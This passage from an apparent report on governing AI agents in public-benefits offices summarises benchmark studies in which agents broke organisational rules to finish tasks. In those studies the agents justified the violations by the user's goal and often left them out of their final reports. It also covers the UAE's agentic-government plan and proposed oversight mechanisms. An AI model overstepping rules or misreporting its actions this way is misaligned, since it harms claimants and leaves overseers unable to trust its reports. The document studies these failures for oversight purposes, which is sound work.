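| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 28.8% | 35.4% (Qwen3-Max) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8% | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.8% | 32.5% (Kimi K2 0905) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 35.9% | 42.5% (MiniMax-M2) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.8% | 39.2% (Qwen3-30B) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 55.6% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |
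| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 40.0% (Grok 4.1) |

Most of the changes between versions could be due to chance, but the increases for GPT and Grok were too large for that. An office that upgraded from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 would have got a more capable agent, but one that was more than three times as likely in these tests to break a rule to reach a target.

How often the models broke the rules also depended on the setting. Models that checked experimental data for a journal submission broke them in 67 per cent of runs, compared with 4.5 per cent when a very similar task involved a grant renewal. An agent that follows the rules in the appeals team could therefore break them in the fraud team. When the models later judged their own violations, they recognised between 61 and 96 per cent of them as unethical, depending on the model, so ignorance was not the main problem.

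*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic office setting. It simulated seven organisations, including a health system and a university, with staff directories, internal documents and chat. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, such as paying an invoice that lacked a second signature. To comply, it had to do part of the work, then stop and report. The researchers varied where the rule appeared and whether the software included an instruction to keep going until the task was finished. The table gives averages for 12 models.

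| Where the rule appeared | Violations without the push to finish | Violations with it |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The models were gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, Muse Glimmer 30B, three sizes of Gemma 4, Qwen 3.8 27B and Flash-Next, DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash, and GLM 5.3 and its Flash version. All have open weights, so the results don't cover the leading closed models. When the rule was in a document and the models were pushed to finish, violation rates ranged from 1 per cent for GLM 5.3 to 90 per cent for gpt-oss-120b.

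In a sample of cases where agents under pressure to finish broke document rules, 89 per cent of the agents had written the rule down before breaking it. They usually justified the violation by citing the user's goal. Their final reports often left out the violation, which the researchers detected from the tools' logs.

This should worry the director, because her decision record is an internal document. If she tells an agent to pay 95 per cent of claims within five days, and her rule about checking claims above 0.6 appears only in that record, many of these models might pay some claims unchecked to meet the target. Repeating the rule in the agent's instructions would help. Having the payment software block any flagged claim until a caseworker releases it would be safer still.

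Both tests have limits. Lee and colleagues gave agents no way to contact a colleague, which a real office could provide, and Li and colleagues caution that their rates don't predict how often agents will misbehave in use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that different benchmarks rank the same models in contradictory ways. In one of the two tests above, gpt-oss-120b broke rules in 36 per cent of runs, and in the other it did so in up to 90 per cent. An office would learn more by testing an agent on copies of the office's own files.

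### The Emirates' plan

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious government plan for AI agents. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". The state news agency WAM reports in *Mohammed bin Rashid reveals new UAE government framework to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) that the government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt agentic AI.

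Senior officials have authority over the change, and each minister or head of a federal body leads the team responsible for it, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes a system of 32 AI assistants that will also advise ministers, evaluating proposals in light of national priorities and recommending what the cabinet should do. A minister with little time to study a proposal could adopt both the recommendation and the system's balance between those priorities.

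In November the cabinet approved a strategy that aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half and improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). None of the announced targets concerns equity or the number of people wrongly refused a service. Together with the assessment of ministers, these targets put heavy weight on speed and give officials who are unsure about an agent a reason to launch it anyway.

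Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, call the plan reckless. They argue that an agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, and that the cause of a mistake is hard to trace because each of the agent's steps builds on the last. Software can partly solve the tracing problem by logging every step an agent takes, which few caseworkers do. But somebody has to read the logs, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the agent's own summary is a poor substitute.

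It isn't yet clear how much the UAE's agents will decide. The April announcement referred to actions "without human intervention", but by August an official, Huda Al Hashimi, described the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The chief information officer of a finance company told Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the country could reach its 50 per cent target if it counted services where AI merely assists. He thought trust and accountability would still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*, a Bulgarian summary of a WAM report, says the first phase consisted mainly of building staff's skills and choosing which services to convert. Mira, the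 concierge agent for the public, is due in March 2027, so it has no results yet.

### When an update needs a new decision

Caputo, who proposed the dossier for government AI systems, also proposes a "material-model-change trigger". If updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a new procedure, as it would if it amended the rule's text.

The benefits office could apply this idea by running the old and new models on the same month's claims. Suppose each flags 1,750 claims, but they have only 1,350 in common. Although the total is unchanged, 400 people would be checked who weren't before, and 400 others would no longer be checked. If most of the newly flagged people are self-employed, the update looks like a change of policy.

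The trigger would make it harder to change priorities through a software update, but it could also delay improvements. An office that had to consult the public before replacing a biased model might keep using the biased one for months. It might need a faster procedure for urgent fixes, with consultation afterwards.

A trigger based on updates also wouldn't catch the problem with the payroll form, because the model stayed the same while the claims changed. The office would need a second trigger based on results, such as a large fall in the share of checks that find an error.

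Caputo's trigger has been proposed but not put into practice. The closest thing in government is probably Canada's rule that departments update their assessments when a system's functions or scope change. But a retrained model could flag different people even if its functions and scope stayed the same.

### Limits set in advance

In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that reviewing outputs comes too late, because designers have already fixed the objectives and their weights. An official may approve the results without seeing those objectives or weights. He calls this the "oversight fallacy". He describes an imaginary city whose AI system coordinates traffic, energy, policing and budgets. The city lets the system set intermediate objectives, and investment gradually shifts to neighbourhoods that already do well. No single decision is clearly wrong,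 but officials cannot fully explain how the system balanced the city's goals.

Santoro proposes four kinds of limit. In the benefits office they might look like this:

- Objectives: the system may not check one group's correct claims at more than twice the rate of another's.
- Data: developers may not train the model on years when staff concentrated on one district.
- Deployment: an agent may ask for missing documents but may not refuse a claim.
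- Retraining and monitoring: the office suspends the model if fewer than 60 per cent of checks find an error.

The last limit would have caught the problem with the payroll form. Governments already use some similar limits, such as DWP's triggers for retraining its advances model. No government appears to have used all four to control an agent that sets its own intermediate goals, and Santoro reports no trial of them.

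Santoro is right that reviewing individual cases can't change the weights, although some staff in the child protection studies caught a model's mistakes. His proposal depends on how an agency enforces the limits. The agents in Lee and colleagues' tests also had limits, but many proceeded after reading them.

### Adjusting how much the AI counts

Instead of deciding once how far to trust a system, an organisation could keep adjusting its trust. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models this as a mixture of the AI's recommendation and one from an older, independently tested method:

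action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

If α is 0, the organisation ignores the AI, and if α is 1, it follows the AI completely. It chooses α to make the following total as large as possible over time:

expected benefit − λ₁ × operational risk − λ₂ × α × belief-at-risk − λ₃ × (distance from the reference)² − λ₄ × cost of intervening

Belief-at-risk is high when the organisation is unsure what situation it is in, when its view has just shifted sharply, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. The formula multiplies belief-at-risk by α, so uncertainty adds nothing if the AI has no influence. The AI does not gain influence just by reporting high confidence, which is sensible because a confident model can be wrong.

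Suppose the AI gives a claim a score of 0.7 and an older points system gives it 0.3. With the AI's weight, α, at 0.9, the combined score is 0.66, so the office checks the claim. A month later the auditors report that the AI has become less reliable, and α falls to 0.5. An identical claim now scores 0.5, and the office pays it at once. The adjustment may improve accuracy, but the office has treated two identical claims differently, and an official would have to explain why to the first claimant.

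Each λ in the formula is also a weight, so someone with decision authority still has to decide how much operational risk matters compared with expected benefit. The director could approve the λs and a maximum for α, and let the software adjust α below that maximum.

Dixon tested the method against five simpler policies on simulated data and past financial markets. The method did best when the AI was good, improving or fragile, but a simpler policy of moving towards the reference did better when the AI was consistently poor. The tests scored each policy on the same kind of total that the method is designed to maximise, which gave the method an advantage. It has not been tested in government, where the effects of a wrong decision are much harder to value in money than those of a bad trade.

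### Stopping to ask a person

The simplest rule is that a system that can't satisfy all its instructions should stop and refer the case to someone with the authority to choose. Governments have long used a basic version, in which a case goes to a person because of its score, as at DWP, or because of the system's impact level, as in Canada. An agent would also have to recognise a conflict mid-task, and the evidence on that comes from simulations.

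The simulations suggest that many agents can refer conflicts if their instructions allow it. Lee and colleagues examined cases in which an agent broke a rule only when the software pushed it to finish. Without the push, the same agent stopped, and 88 per cent of the time it cited the rule or a missing approval. So an office that wants agents to refer conflicts shouldn't also tell them never to leave a task unfinished. It should also deny them access to emergency options, because agents most often broke rules by using an exception meant for other circumstances.

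If an agent handled all 10,000 claims and referred 2 per cent of them to staff, reviewing the referrals at 12 minutes each would take 40 hours a month. At 20 per cent it would take 400 hours, or about three full-time caseworkers, and the office cannot recruit them during the hiring freeze. A manager might then tell the agent to refer fewer claims, which would again change how the office balances speed against accuracy.

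The person who receives the referral also needs the power to settle it. A caseworker can decide whether one claimant's eviction justifies paying a claim before checking it, but if the agent refers 50 such claims in a month, the director should hear about it, just as she should hear about repeated overrides.
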